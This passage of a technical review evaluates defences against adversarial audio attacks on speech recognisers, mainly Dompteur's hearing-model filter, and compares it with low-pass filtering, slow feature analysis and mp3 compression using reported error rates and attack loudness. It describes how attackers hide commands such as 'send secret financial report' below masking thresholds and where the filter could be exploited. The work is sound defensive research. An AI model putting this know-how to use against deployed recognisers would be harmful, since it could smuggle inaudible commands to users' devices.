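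A low-pass filter is much simpler. The one in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) starts to weaken sound at 7,000 Hz and blocks it from 7,500 Hz upwards, however loud it is. It would therefore remove a clearly audible hiss at 7,800 Hz and keep the inaudible 40 dB component at 1,170 Hz. Like the upper limit of Dompteur's band-pass filter, it prevents an attacker from using the highest frequencies, but it lets through lower-frequency perturbations hidden by masking.

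The same study also tests slow feature analysis, which keeps the part of a signal that changes most slowly. The method first needs several signals made from the recording, for example copies shifted in time. It centres these signals on zero and rescales them so that they all vary equally. It then calculates how much they change from one moment to the next, finds the weighted combination that changes least, and discards the rest. The quantity to minimise is the average squared change,

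$$\text{average over } t \text{ of } \left(y(t+1) - y(t)\right)^2,$$

where y is the combined signal. The rescaling is necessary because a constant signal would otherwise always win, and it would contain no speech.

For example, the signals 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 and 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 both average zero and have the same energy. The first changes only once, so its average squared change is 4/7. The second changes at every step, so its average is 4. Slow feature analysis would keep the first and discard the second.

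Slow feature analysis doesn't consider loudness or masking when choosing what to remove. Because a high whistle changes quickly, the method tends to remove it even when it is audible, and it can keep a low hum that nobody hears. It may still make attacks harder, but it doesn't specifically force them to become audible, which is what Dompteur is meant to do.

### Where the hearing model falls short

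The thresholds describe a typical listener, so some people may hear sounds that the filter treats as masked. According to Painter and Spanias, the formula for the absolute threshold represents a young person with acute hearing. The filter therefore also keeps some sounds that many older people can't hear, particularly at high frequencies.

The playback level is a larger problem, because the software has to guess it. Schönherr and colleagues set the loudest component of each recording to 95 dB, close to the 96 dB in the standard, so a whisper and a shout get the same maximum level. On this scale, a 1,000 Hz component has to be more than 90 dB weaker than the loudest one to fall below the absolute threshold, so that threshold removes very little at the frequencies where people hear well. Far more of the recording would be inaudible if a phone played it quietly.

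The guess also affects masking, because masking spreads further up in frequency when the masker is loud. Suppose the tone from the earlier example plays at 50 dB but the software treats it as 70 dB. A component at 1,170 Hz that is 28 dB weaker than the tone plays at 22 dB. The formulas put the true threshold there at 18.3 dB, so a listener could just hear the component. But the software places it at 42 dB, below its calculated threshold of 45.7 dB, and deletes it. Uneven loudspeakers add further error. For such reasons, according to the review of audio coding, practical encoders often avoid relying on the full masking effect, so that the music still sounds good on unknown equipment.

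The model also largely ignores temporal masking. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe it as a property of hearing, but they define their thresholds through masking between frequencies. O'Reilly's *Example Codec Perceptual Model* describes how the MPEG-1 model likewise estimates only simultaneous masking, one frame at a time. At 16,000 samples per second, a frame of 512 samples lasts 32 milliseconds, and the model treats everything within it as simultaneous. The filter can therefore keep inaudible sounds or delete audible ones. A faint click 60 milliseconds after a slammed door falls in a later frame, so the filter may keep it even though the slam still masks it, and an attacker could in principle exploit this. A faint sound 15 milliseconds before a loud vowel may fall in the same frame as the vowel, and the filter may delete it. According to Painter and Spanias, significant masking before a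 loud sound lasts only 1 to 2 milliseconds, so a listener might well have heard it.

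## Filtering the training data, the input, or both

Dompteur filters both its training recordings and its input, but only the input filter directly blocks hidden perturbations. If the input filter deletes a faint sound at 1,170 Hz, that sound never reaches the neural network, regardless of the network's training.

An ordinary recogniser is trained on complete recordings, so it makes more errors on filtered speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that unmodified Kaldi made about 50% more errors on such speech. Training on filtered speech avoids most of this increase. It also helps security indirectly, because the developer can use a larger margin Φ before the error rate becomes unacceptable.

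Filtering only the training data does not train a recogniser to ignore inaudible sound. To train a network to ignore a hiss, a developer would normally add the hiss to some recordings and leave their transcripts unchanged, so that responding to it causes errors. If no training recording contains the hiss, training never penalises the network for responding to it.

### Weights that training never changes

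Suppose that a very small network computes

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

where x₁ measures sound at 1,000 Hz and x₂ measures sound at 7,500 Hz. Training starts from random weights and changes each weight in proportion to its input. If a filter keeps x₂ at zero in every training recording, w₂ never changes. A weight that started at 0.3 is still 0.3 at the end. This does no harm while the filter also cleans the input, because 0.3 times zero is zero. Without the input filter, an attacker who sets x₂ to 10 raises the output by 3.

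Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that larger networks can have the same weakness. They studied networks with one layer of m hidden units, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of the inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. The network has d inputs, and the training data never varies in ℓ independent directions. At any point that fits the training data, the gradient in the missing directions is, with high probability, at least

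$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{2d}},$$

where k is the number of hidden units with a non-zero output. The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change. Dompteur's band-pass filter removes 15% of the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz. If 15% of the directions are missing and half the units are active, the bound is about 0.19. Cutting the missing share to a quarter only halves the bound.

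A large gradient doesn't guarantee that an attack exists. But Melamed and colleagues also proved that when a network has many more missing directions than hidden units, a small perturbation in those directions can reverse its decision. The same perturbation works on many inputs.

They found that the developer can remedy this by starting with smaller random weights or by using L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If each step multiplies w₂ by 0.999, it falls from 0.3 to about 0.002 after 5,000 steps, and the attacker's input of 10 then adds only 0.02 to the output. So whether a network trained only on filtered data responds to the missing sound depends on settings unrelated to human hearing, such as the size of the initial weights and the regularisation.

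The theorem fits a band-pass filter better than a psychoacoustic one. A band-pass filter always removes the same frequencies, while a psychoacoustic filter may delete the component at 1,170 Hz in one frame and keep it in the next. Training with a psychoacoustic filter therefore adjusts the weights for 1,170 Hz, but only on sounds loud enough to pass the filter. The network's response to fainter sounds is hard to predict. Melamed and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover speech recognisers.

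### Five recognisers for spoken digits

*Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, by Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, reports the most direct experiment. They trained small hybrid recognisers on TIDIGITS, a collection of about 8,000 recordings of spoken digits. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the vocabulary was the digits 0 to 9, with both "oh" and "zero" for 0.

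The five models differed only in their training audio. One used the original recordings, and another used the originals plus copies processed with slow feature analysis. The other three used only processed recordings, one with slow feature analysis, one with a low-pass filter at 7,000 Hz, and one with both. Pizarro and colleagues trained every model five times from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

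For each attack they drew a random target of one to five digits, found its best timing with forced alignment, and computed a perturbation by gradient descent. They tested 1,000 attacked and 1,000 ordinary recordings, first without a filter on the input and then with the same processing that the model's training audio had received. For ordinary speech, the table gives the WER against the true text. For attacks, it gives the WER against the target, so a higher number is better for the defender:

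| Training audio | Ordinary speech, input unfiltered | Ordinary speech, input filtered | Attack, input unfiltered | Attack, input filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.79% | not tested | 10.46% | not tested |
| original and slow features | 1.01% | 2.76% | 11.86% | 48.01% |
| slow features | 2.71% | 2.28% | 12.66% | 43.50% |
| low-pass | 1.07% | 0.80% | 11.78% | 44.32% |
| slow features and low-pass | 2.62% | 2.21% | 9.99% | 94.14% |

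Filtering only the training audio gave no measurable protection. The WER against the target stayed between 10 and 13%, and none of the four models differed significantly from the one trained on original recordings. When Pizarro and colleagues also filtered the input, the WER rose to 44% with the low-pass filter and 94% with both filters. The networks were the same in both tests, so the increase came from filtering the input.

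Results from the model trained on both original and processed recordings support this explanation. With a filtered input, it resisted attacks about as well as the model trained only on slow features, even though its training audio included the sound that slow feature analysis removes. Pizarro and colleagues didn't test filtering the input to the model trained only on original recordings, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of input filtering alone.

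A high WER against the target doesn't mean the recogniser recovers what the speaker said. In one example, the speaker says "five seven" and the attack changes the transcription to "eight six five". After either slow feature analysis or the low-pass filter, the output is "five five", which matches neither the speaker's words nor the attacked transcription.

The attack was not adaptive, so the results with a filtered input might otherwise have been worse. An attacker who knew about the low-pass filter could put the whole perturbation below 7,000 Hz. Pizarro and colleagues left such attacks and tests with larger vocabularies to future work.

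This objection doesn't apply to the results with an unfiltered input, because there was no filter for the attacker to account for. But the limit on the perturbation in those tests was 0.5, five times the highest limit in a separate series of tests. Filtered training might still force an attacker to use a somewhat larger perturbation, and error rates measured at such a high limit wouldn't show it. Pizarro and colleagues also didn't measure how loud the attacks sounded, and neither of their filters models hearing.

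No comparable test exists for Dompteur. Eisenhofer and colleagues switched off its psychoacoustic filter and gave it unfiltered speech, but only speech without adversarial changes. They didn't attack a model trained on filtered data and given unfiltered input. They also didn't attack unmodified Kaldi with the filter on its input, which would have shown how much of the protection remains without retraining.

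As a sanity check, they ran the original hiding attack of Schönherr and colleagues against the complete system. As expected, the attack never succeeded, because it only perturbs the parts of the sound that the filter deletes. The input filter is enough to explain that result, so the test doesn't show whether the network itself had become less sensitive to inaudible sound.

### Training on compressed speech

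An mp3 encoder uses a model of hearing, so it is closer to a psychoacoustic filter than a low-pass filter is. In *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020) trained four end-to-end recognisers on VoxForge, a collection of about 130 hours of English speech. One model used the uncompressed recordings, and the other three used mp3 versions at 128, 64 and 24 kilobits per second (kbps), where a lower number means stronger compression.

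Their attack was untargeted and very simple. It computed the gradient and raised or lowered every feature by the same fixed amount. Since this altered the features and not the audio, Andronic and colleagues had to convert the altered features back into sound before they could compress it. They measured the character error rate (CER), which is calculated like the WER but counts letters, against the true text. Here a lower number is better for the defender:

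| Training audio | Ordinary speech | Attacked features | Attack converted to audio | Audio after compression to 24 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncompressed | 17.8% | 70.5% | 62.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 kbps | 18.8% | 72.3% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| 64 kbps | 18.6% | 71.8% | 63.1% | 56.5% |
| 24 kbps | 20.2% | 69.0% | 60.5% | 55.3% |

Training on compressed speech made almost no difference to the CER under attack, which was between 69.0 and 72.3% for all four models. The attacked recordings had the same compression as the model's training audio, but the attacker added the perturbation after compression, so compression could not remove it. This matches the result for digits, which came from a different type of recogniser and a different attack.

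Compressing the attacked audio helped a little. Andronic and colleagues report that the character error rate (CER) fell by 19 to 21% relative to the attacked features, but more than half of that drop came from converting the features into sound. Compression itself lowered the CER by only 5 to 7 percentage points, leaving it far above the 18 to 20% for ordinary speech.

These attacks are also a poor test of whether an encoder removes hidden sound. Andronic and colleagues did not try to hide the perturbation, and in most of the attacked recordings it had more energy than the speech. An encoder that works as intended should keep most of a sound that loud. The small improvement may have come from the encoder disturbing a finely adjusted perturbation, as the conversion into sound also did.

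Compression had the opposite effect on speech with ordinary noise. Andronic and colleagues added white noise, pink noise, brown noise or a babble of voices at six levels each, and compression raised the CER of the model trained on uncompressed speech in all 24 cases. The CER rose from 19.1% to 29.1% with white noise 30 dB below the speech, and from 35.8% to 48.2% with babble 10 dB below the speech.

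The unfamiliar format probably explains part of this increase. It can't explain all of it, because *MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness against Adversarial Noise* (Andronic, 2020), the thesis behind the paper, reports similar behaviour for the models trained on mp3 audio. Andronic suggests that the encoder removes useful parts of the speech along with the noise. A psychoacoustic filter could do the same.

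In her thesis, Andronic also tested attacks made from audio in a different format from the training audio. The model trained on uncompressed speech had a CER of 62.2% on attacks made from uncompressed recordings, but 50.7 to 53.8% on attacks made from mp3 recordings. Andronic attributes the difference to the mismatched formats, but cautions that she can't separate this effect from that of compression.

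A simpler possible explanation is that she generated each set of attacks with the model trained on the same format, so the mismatched attacks were aimed at a different network. Attacks are often much less effective on another network, even one trained on the same data. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) describes five recognisers that differed only in their random seeds. An attack that tried to put the word "But" at the start of the transcription succeeded 96 to 100% of the time on the network it was computed for, and 11 to 28% of the time on the other four.

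### Compressing only the input

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested compression on the input without retraining the recognisers. They ran an untargeted attack on Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 with 1,000 recordings, then compressed the attacked audio to an mp3 at 8 kbps, which is much stronger compression than Andronic and colleagues used. The WER here is against the true text:

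| Recogniser | Ordinary speech | Attack | Attack after mp3 compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 5.25% | 38.46% | 19.59% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.94% | 10.06% | 17.51% |

Compression halved Whisper's errors but increased wav2vec 2.0's. The attack had affected the two recognisers very differently, yet after compression both had error rates between 17 and 20%. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably came from the compression. Training on filtered speech is meant to prevent such errors.

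Gentler processing of the input reduces this problem. Prescott and colleagues also tried neural codecs, networks trained to compress audio and reconstruct it. At about half the mp3's data rate, three codecs reduced WER under attack to 8.9–11.1% for Whisper and 5.2–6.3% for wav2vec 2.0. The attacker ignored the compression in these comparisons, and the codecs' advantage depended on how well the attacker accounted for them.

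### Speech collections made from mp3 files

Many speech recognisers have already been trained on compressed speech, whether or not their developers saw it as a defence. LibriSpeech, a standard dataset of about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks, takes its audio from mp3 files on LibriVox, where volunteers publish recordings of books. The original mp3s are available on the dataset's download page, OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*.

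The much larger Multilingual LibriSpeech also comes from LibriVox and contains about 44,500 hours of English, according to Hugging Face's *mls eng 10k*. A modified copy, Hugging Face's *mls eng 10k aug*, lists source files with names ending in "64kb.mp3", which suggests compression at 64 kbps, though a user's copy is weak evidence for the whole collection.

Recognisers trained on LibriSpeech are easy to attack. Qin and colleagues succeeded with all 1,000 of their masked attacks on one of them, Lingvo. *DistriBlock* (2023) reports masked attacks on two English recognisers of different designs, using 100 recordings for each. The attacks produced the exact target text 98 times on one and 100 times on the other. They worked about as well on recognisers for Mandarin, German and Italian.

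*There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) compares Whisper with a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech. Whisper was no more robust to untargeted attacks, but it resisted targeted ones better, although they still succeeded on 50 to 90% of sentences. The LibriSpeech model therefore gained no visible advantage from training on audio that came from mp3s. The comparison is loose, though, because Whisper had far more training data, much of which was probably compressed too.

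These results show that a recogniser trained on mp3-compressed speech can still respond to perturbations hidden by masking. They don't show that training on psychoacoustically filtered speech would fail in the same way. An mp3 encoder rounds much of the masked sound instead of deleting it, so LibriSpeech still contains inaudible sound that a network can learn from.

The attacks on LibriSpeech models also don't show how well an input filter works, because the audio was not compressed or filtered after the attacker added the perturbation. Nobody trained the same recognisers on uncompressed versions of the same books as a control. Andronic and colleagues' four models come closest to such a control, but only for attacks that people could hear.

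## The cost in accuracy on ordinary speech

A filter that deletes sound may also delete information the recogniser uses. To measure the loss in accuracy, Eisenhofer and colleagues trained Kaldi on about 81 hours of sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on 333 other sentences, about 42 minutes of speech without any attacks. They trained three models for each filter setting and reported the one with the lowest WER against the true text.

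The 333 sentences contain 5,643 words, so one percentage point of WER is about 56 errors. Unmodified Kaldi had a WER of 5.90%, which is 333 errors, or an average of one per sentence.

### Limiting the frequency range

For the band-pass filter, Eisenhofer and colleagues tried six lower limits and six upper limits in every combination, including no limit at either end. The table gives the WER for 16 of the 36 combinations:

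| Lower limit | No upper limit | 7,000 Hz | 5,000 Hz | 3,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.90% | 5.72% | 5.71% | 6.18% |
| 200 Hz | 5.94% | 5.55% | 5.76% | 5.92% |
| 300 Hz | 6.10% | 5.90% | 5.94% | 6.40% |
| 500 Hz | 6.52% | 6.50% | 6.33% | 7.09% |

The best band, 200 to 7,000 Hz, gave 313 errors, compared with 333 for unmodified Kaldi. Accuracy generally fell slowly as the band narrowed further. A band of 300 to 3,000 Hz, slightly narrower than that of a traditional telephone line, gave 28 more errors than unmodified Kaldi, and the narrowest band, 500 to 3,000 Hz, gave 67 more.

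Eisenhofer and colleagues take this as evidence that the recordings contain sound Kaldi doesn't need. They suggest a band-pass filter might improve speech recognisers in general, but say this needs more research.

### Raising the margin

The psychoacoustic filter made Kaldi less accurate at every margin they tried:

| Margin Φ | WER without band-pass | WER with band-pass | Errors with band-pass |
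|---|---|---|---|
| no psychoacoustic filter | 5.90% | 5.55% | 313 |
| −3 dB | 6.06% | 5.83% | 329 |
| 0 dB | 6.50% | 6.10% | 344 |
| 3 dB | 6.68% | 6.13% | 346 |
| 6 dB | 6.72% | 6.45% | 364 |
| 9 dB | 6.75% | 6.68% | 377 |
| 12 dB | 7.62% | 7.37% | 416 |
| 13 dB | 7.76% | 7.74% | 437 |
| 14 dB | 8.05% | 7.83% | 442 |

At Φ = 0, the hearing-model filter removes only sound that the model classifies as inaudible. It added 34 errors without the band-pass filter and 31 with it. With both filters, Dompteur made 11 more errors than unmodified Kaldi, because the band-pass filter reduced errors enough to offset most of the increase.

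The increase of about 10% at Φ = 0 is similar to the increase of about 13% in character error rate that Andronic and colleagues found when training and testing on mp3 at 24 kbps. The error rates alone don't show why removing inaudible sound reduces accuracy. Kaldi may have been using faint details that people can't hear, or the filter may have deleted some audible speech because its thresholds are approximate. The filter could also make the features less stable, because a component close to the threshold may be present in one frame and gone in the next, and the logarithm turns that into a large jump.

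Larger margins delete sound that people can hear, including the fainter parts of speech. Without the band-pass filter, raising the margin Φ from 0 to 9 dB added 14 errors, and raising it from 9 to 12 dB added another 49. With the filter, the same two increases added 33 and 39 errors.

The margins that stop most attacks also reduce accuracy the most. An adaptive attacker eventually succeeded on all 50 test recordings at Φ = 0, but on only two at Φ = 12. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against a white-box attacker. They report that this raises the word error rate by at least 1.82 percentage points from the 5.55% that Kaldi achieved with the band-pass filter alone. At 12 dB, that is 103 more errors, or roughly one more in every three sentences, and a user would see an error about every 14 words instead of every 18. Compared with unmodified Kaldi, the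 increase is 83 errors, or 25%.

At Φ = 14, none of the 50 attacks worked, and the loss in accuracy rose to 129 errors, counted the same way. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a smaller margin might be enough if the attacker has to play the audio through a loudspeaker, but they didn't test this.

### Which differences could be chance

Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the recordings in random order, so two runs of the same setup produce different recognisers. *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech* (2016) describes 50 networks trained on the same 45 hours of news broadcasts, differing only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Their word error rates ranged from 15.6% to 17.1%.

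They also calculated that, with a standard significance test at the 95% level, one run came out significantly better than another from the same setup 35% of the time. The best of two runs did so 54.7% of the time, and the best of five 81.9%.

Eisenhofer and colleagues ran every setting three times, which is fairer than comparing the best of several runs with a single baseline run. But the best of three still varies by luck, about three-quarters as much as a single run if results are normally distributed. It also tends to be better than the result a developer would get by training once.

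The band-pass filter's gain of 0.35 points is also probably partly luck, because its band of 200 to 7,000 Hz was the best of 36 similar settings. Twelve of the settings combine an upper limit between 4,000 and 7,000 Hz with a lower limit of 100 Hz, 200 Hz or none. Eleven of these beat unmodified Kaldi, but their average WER was 5.73%, a gain of about 10 errors, compared with 20 for the best setting.

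The results for the psychoacoustic filter provide a better check, because they were not used to choose the band. At all eight margins, the model with the band-pass filter made fewer errors than the one without it, by an average of 14. The band-pass filter therefore probably helps on these recordings, though by less than 0.35 points.

It is less certain to help on other recordings. The 333 sentences come from only eight speakers, who read about 40 each, according to *November 1992 ARPA Continuous Speech Recognition Benchmark Tests Corpora and Instructions* (1994), which NIST, the US standards agency, published with the recordings. The improvement of 20 fewer errors averages 2.5 per speaker, and a low hum in one person's recordings could account for much of it.

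*Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) describes a way to calculate a confidence interval for the difference in word error rate (WER) between two recognisers. A program draws speakers at random from the test set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the difference. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. The program keeps each speaker's sentences together because errors on one person's speech tend to have the same causes. Eisenhofer and colleagues report no confidence intervals for their error rates.

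They also appear to have chosen the band and the best runs using the same sentences they used to report accuracy. The *Wall Street Journal* collection has a separate set of 503 sentences for such choices, which *End-to-End Speech Recognition with High-Frame-Rate Features Extraction* (2019) uses for validation. Using that set would have kept the accuracy measurement on the 333 test sentences unbiased.

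The loss of accuracy from a large margin is much harder to explain by chance. The WER rose at every step in both columns of the table, and the 103 extra errors at Φ = 12 are five times the number that the band-pass filter appeared to remove. Single steps, such as the one from 7.74% to 7.83%, could still be due to chance.

### Noise, distance and stronger recognisers

The test sentences were easy to recognise. The speakers read prepared text, and Kaldi's standard recipe uses the recordings from a headset microphone close to the mouth. Eisenhofer and colleagues didn't measure accuracy in noisy rooms or with quiet speakers, and the eight speakers in the test can't represent many accents.

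Some harder material was available. According to NIST, a second microphone recorded every sentence at the same time, and the discs also contain spontaneous dictation. Eisenhofer and colleagues have published their trained models and code, so other researchers could test Dompteur on these recordings.

An older experiment with mp3 suggests that distance and noise could matter a great deal. Pollak and Behunek, in *Accuracy of MP3 Speech Recognition Under Real-Word Conditions* (2011), trained recognisers for spoken Czech digits on office recordings from four microphones. The training and test audio had the same compression. They used two common ways of computing features, called MFCC and PLP. The table gives word accuracy, so higher is better:

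| Distance from the mouth | MFCC, uncompressed | MFCC, 24 kbps | PLP, uncompressed | PLP, 24 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 95.2% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| 10 cm | 92.4% | 37.7% | 89.4% | 88.2% |
| 0.5–1 m | 89.5% | 38.7% | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| 3 m | 61.2% | 27.9% | 64.6% | 28.7% |

Compression did little harm with the headset but more than halved accuracy at 3 metres, where the recordings had the most noise and distortion. At distances in between, the effect depended heavily on the features used. Frame length also mattered: with the usual 25-millisecond frames and MFCC features, even mild compression at 160 kbps reduced headset accuracy from 96.9 to 76.3%, but with 32-millisecond frames it fell only from 95.2 to 93.2%. Pollak and Behunek explain that shorter frames separate frequencies less finely, so the encoder's deletion of some components distorts the features more.

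These figures can't predict Dompteur's accuracy, because the recognisers had no neural network and mp3 compression differs from Dompteur's filter. Stronger compression didn't always lower accuracy. At 10 centimetres with MFCC features, accuracy rose from 83.3% at 160 kbps to 88.5% at 32 kbps, so the amount of discarded sound can't fully explain the differences. But the results show that compression can reduce accuracy only slightly with a headset and much more at a distance.

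Noise could plausibly hurt Dompteur too, although Eisenhofer and colleagues didn't test the following explanation. The filter computes its thresholds from everything in the recording, so the sound of a fan raises them. Vowels are usually loud enough to stay above the threshold, but consonants such as "f" and "th" are much weaker. Suppose part of the "f" in "fold" is at 35 dB, and the fan raises the threshold there from 20 to 28 dB. A listener can still hear the sound, but at Φ = 12 the filter deletes it, because the level needed to keep it has risen from 32 to 40 dB. If the rest of the "f" is deleted as well, the recogniser receives something close to "old". Pollak and Behunek mention a similar effect in mp3 files, where masking can suppress a speech sound at the start or end of a word.

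The filter might also improve accuracy by removing faint noise between words. Mp3 compression brought no such benefit in the noise tests by Andronic and colleagues, but only an experiment with Dompteur could show whether the filter helps accuracy more than it hurts it.

A quiet voice should cause less trouble in a silent room, provided that Dompteur scales every recording to the same maximum level, as the same group's earlier attack software does. In a noisy room, the voice is closer to the level of the noise, so the filter would probably delete more of the voice.

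The loss of accuracy for a stronger recogniser is also unknown. Papers With Code 2's *Speech Recognition on WSJ eval92*, a community leaderboard for the same test sentences, lists two systems from 2021 with a WER of 1.3%, or about 73 errors each. Kaldi makes 103 more errors with a margin of 12 dB, an increase of about a third. The same proportional increase would add about 24 errors to one of the 2021 systems, while another 103 errors would more than double its total.

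A larger network with more training data might fill in deleted sounds from context and so lose less accuracy. Better tuning might also reduce the loss for Kaldi, since Eisenhofer and colleagues kept the default training settings, which Kaldi's developers chose for unfiltered speech.

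## Attack success and loudness against a filtered recogniser

A larger margin Φ lowers accuracy but should make successful attacks rarer, louder or both. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested this by attacking unmodified Kaldi and seven versions of Dompteur with margins from 0 to 14 dB and the same band-pass filter of 200 to 7,000 Hz.

### The attack

The carriers were 50 of the 333 test sentences, each between 4.1 and 5.7 seconds long. The target text was always "send secret financial report". It has 24 phones, so an attacker has to fit about 4.8 phones into each second of audio, a rate Schönherr and colleagues had recommended. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose recordings and a target that were easy to attack because they wanted to measure the effect of the filter, not the difficulty of the task.

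The adaptive white-box attacker computed gradients through both filters. The altered files went straight into the recogniser instead of being played through a loudspeaker in a room. Each attack ran for at most 2,000 rounds.

The attacker also has to choose a learning rate, which sets how much each round changes the audio. Smaller steps generally add less noise, but the attack gets stuck and fails more often. Eisenhofer and colleagues ran every attack at four learning rates: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. (Their results table lists the second as 0.01, but their text gives 0.10, which fits the results better.) For each recording, they kept the quietest successful attack, as an attacker with time to try all four rates would.

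For comparison, they attacked unmodified Kaldi with and without psychoacoustic hiding:

| System attacked | Successful attacks | Mean SNRseg | SNRseg of the quietest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, without hiding | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB | 14.44 dB |
| Kaldi, with hiding | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB | 18.50 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB | 10.63 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB | 8.31 dB |
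| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB | 5.53 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB | 3.23 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB | −13.56 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 of 50 | −13.71 dB | −11.73 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – | – |

The original hiding attack never worked against Dompteur, so every success against it comes from the adaptive attack.

The filter stopped no attacks at margins up to 3 dB. Most of its effect on the success rate came between 6 and 12 dB, where successful attacks fell from 46 to 2, a drop far too large to be chance. The attacks also became louder as the margin grew, except from 12 to 13 dB, where each average covers only two recordings.

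### Success and loudness together

A success rate means little on its own when the attack has no loudness limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attack without a limit should eventually succeed every time, since it can turn the input into a real example of the target, here the spoken command. A rate below 100% therefore shows that the search failed to find a working file, not that none exists.

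The same guidelines recommend plotting the success rate against the size of the perturbation, or fixing a limit and counting every louder attack as a failure. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also favours curves over single numbers, and warns that studies reporting success at a fixed limit are hard to compare with those reporting a typical perturbation size. Eisenhofer and colleagues published no such curve, only the number of successful attacks, their mean SNRseg and the quietest one.

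The results at each learning rate still allow a rough count of successful attacks if a negative SNRseg is treated as a failure. At Φ = 12, no attack meets this criterion. At Φ = 9, the two larger learning rates never gave a positive SNRseg. The two smaller ones succeeded four and ten times, but the ten had a mean SNRseg of −1.31 dB, so at least one of them was negative. At most 13 of the 50 recordings therefore meet the criterion, compared with the 27 successes in the table. The same reasoning gives at most 31 at Φ = 6, instead of 46.

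The 0 dB limit is arbitrary and does not mark the point at which people notice an attack. But the exercise suggests that a 9 dB margin restricts the attacker considerably more than the 54% success rate implies.

### Where the 24.33 dB comes from

Eisenhofer and colleagues summarise their result by saying that Dompteur forces the attacker to add an average of 24.33 dB of noise. The figure is the difference between two entries in the table, the hidden attacks on Kaldi and the attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 12:

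$$8.71 - (-15.62) = 24.33 \text{ dB}$$

The 24.33 dB difference is between an average SNRseg over 37 recordings and an average over two. Those two attacks had an SNRseg of −13.56 and −17.69 dB. If only the quieter attack had worked, the difference would be 22.27 dB, and if only the louder one had, it would be 26.40 dB. The other 48 attacks in that setting failed, so 24.33 dB isn't how much louder an attack on a filtered recogniser typically has to be.

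The choice of baseline matters less. Eisenhofer and colleagues also report an increase of 21.42 dB over the attack on Kaldi without hiding. The attacks in that comparison are more alike, because the adaptive attack had no reason to keep its changes below a threshold where the filter would delete them. The comparison with hidden attacks is more relevant to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed and would have used hiding against Kaldi.

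A margin of 9 dB offers a firmer estimate, because 27 attacks succeeded there. The increase is 15.85 dB over the hidden attacks and 12.94 dB over the others:

| Margin | Successes | Increase over Kaldi with hiding | Increase over Kaldi without hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ = 0 | 50 | 5.35 dB | 2.44 dB |
| Φ = 3 | 50 | 7.86 dB | 4.95 dB |
| Φ = 6 | 46 | 13.42 dB | 10.51 dB |
| Φ = 9 | 27 | 15.85 dB | 12.94 dB |
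| Φ = 12 | 2 | 24.33 dB | 21.42 dB |

Even these differences aren't strictly comparable, since each mean covers only the recordings on which the attack worked. As the margin grows, the hardest recordings drop out. These would probably have needed the loudest perturbations, so the averages can look better for the attacker than they should. At the smallest learning rate, for example, the mean SNRseg rose slightly from 1.21 to 1.50 dB when the margin went from 6 to 9 dB, even though the number of successes fell from ten to four.

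Because of this selection, the 24.33 dB increase is probably an underestimate for the two recordings it is based on. If they were unusually easy to attack, the attacks on Kaldi would also have been quieter than average on them, and the increase on those two recordings would be larger. Checking this would require comparing the attacks on each recording, which can't be done from the published averages. The average for the hidden attacks on Kaldi has the same problem, because it leaves out 13 of the 50 recordings.

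Eisenhofer and colleagues add that the perturbations had, on average, ten times more energy than the original audio, but an SNRseg of −15.62 dB corresponds to a factor of about 36. Neither factor describes the total energy in the file, because pauses sharply lower SNRseg.

In an invented recording with two segments, the carrier has 1,000 units of energy in a vowel and 0.1 in a pause, and the perturbation has 100 in each. The ratios are 10 dB and −30 dB, so the SNRseg is −10 dB, which suggests that the perturbation has ten times as much energy as the speech. Over the whole recording, however, the speech has five times as much energy as the perturbation. A strongly negative SNRseg can therefore mean loud noise in the pauses and moderate noise elsewhere, which people would still easily hear.

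### Removing only what is inaudible

The setting Φ = 0 tests the original idea most directly, and all 50 attacks succeeded. The mean energy of the perturbations was about 3.4 times that of the hidden ones on Kaldi and about 1.8 times that of those made without hiding.

The second difference is small, and it disappears when the attacks use the same learning rate. The table gives the number of successes and their mean SNRseg:

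| Learning rate | Kaldi, without hiding | Dompteur, Φ = 0 | Dompteur, Φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 at 5.80 dB | 31 at 6.03 dB | 28 at 3.61 dB |
| 0.1 | 50 at 2.15 dB | 38 at 3.74 dB | 34 at 0.47 dB |
| 0.5 | 49 at −8.54 dB | 48 at −3.78 dB | 44 at −6.51 dB |
| 1 | 50 at −13.68 dB | 49 at −7.44 dB | 50 at −10.50 dB |

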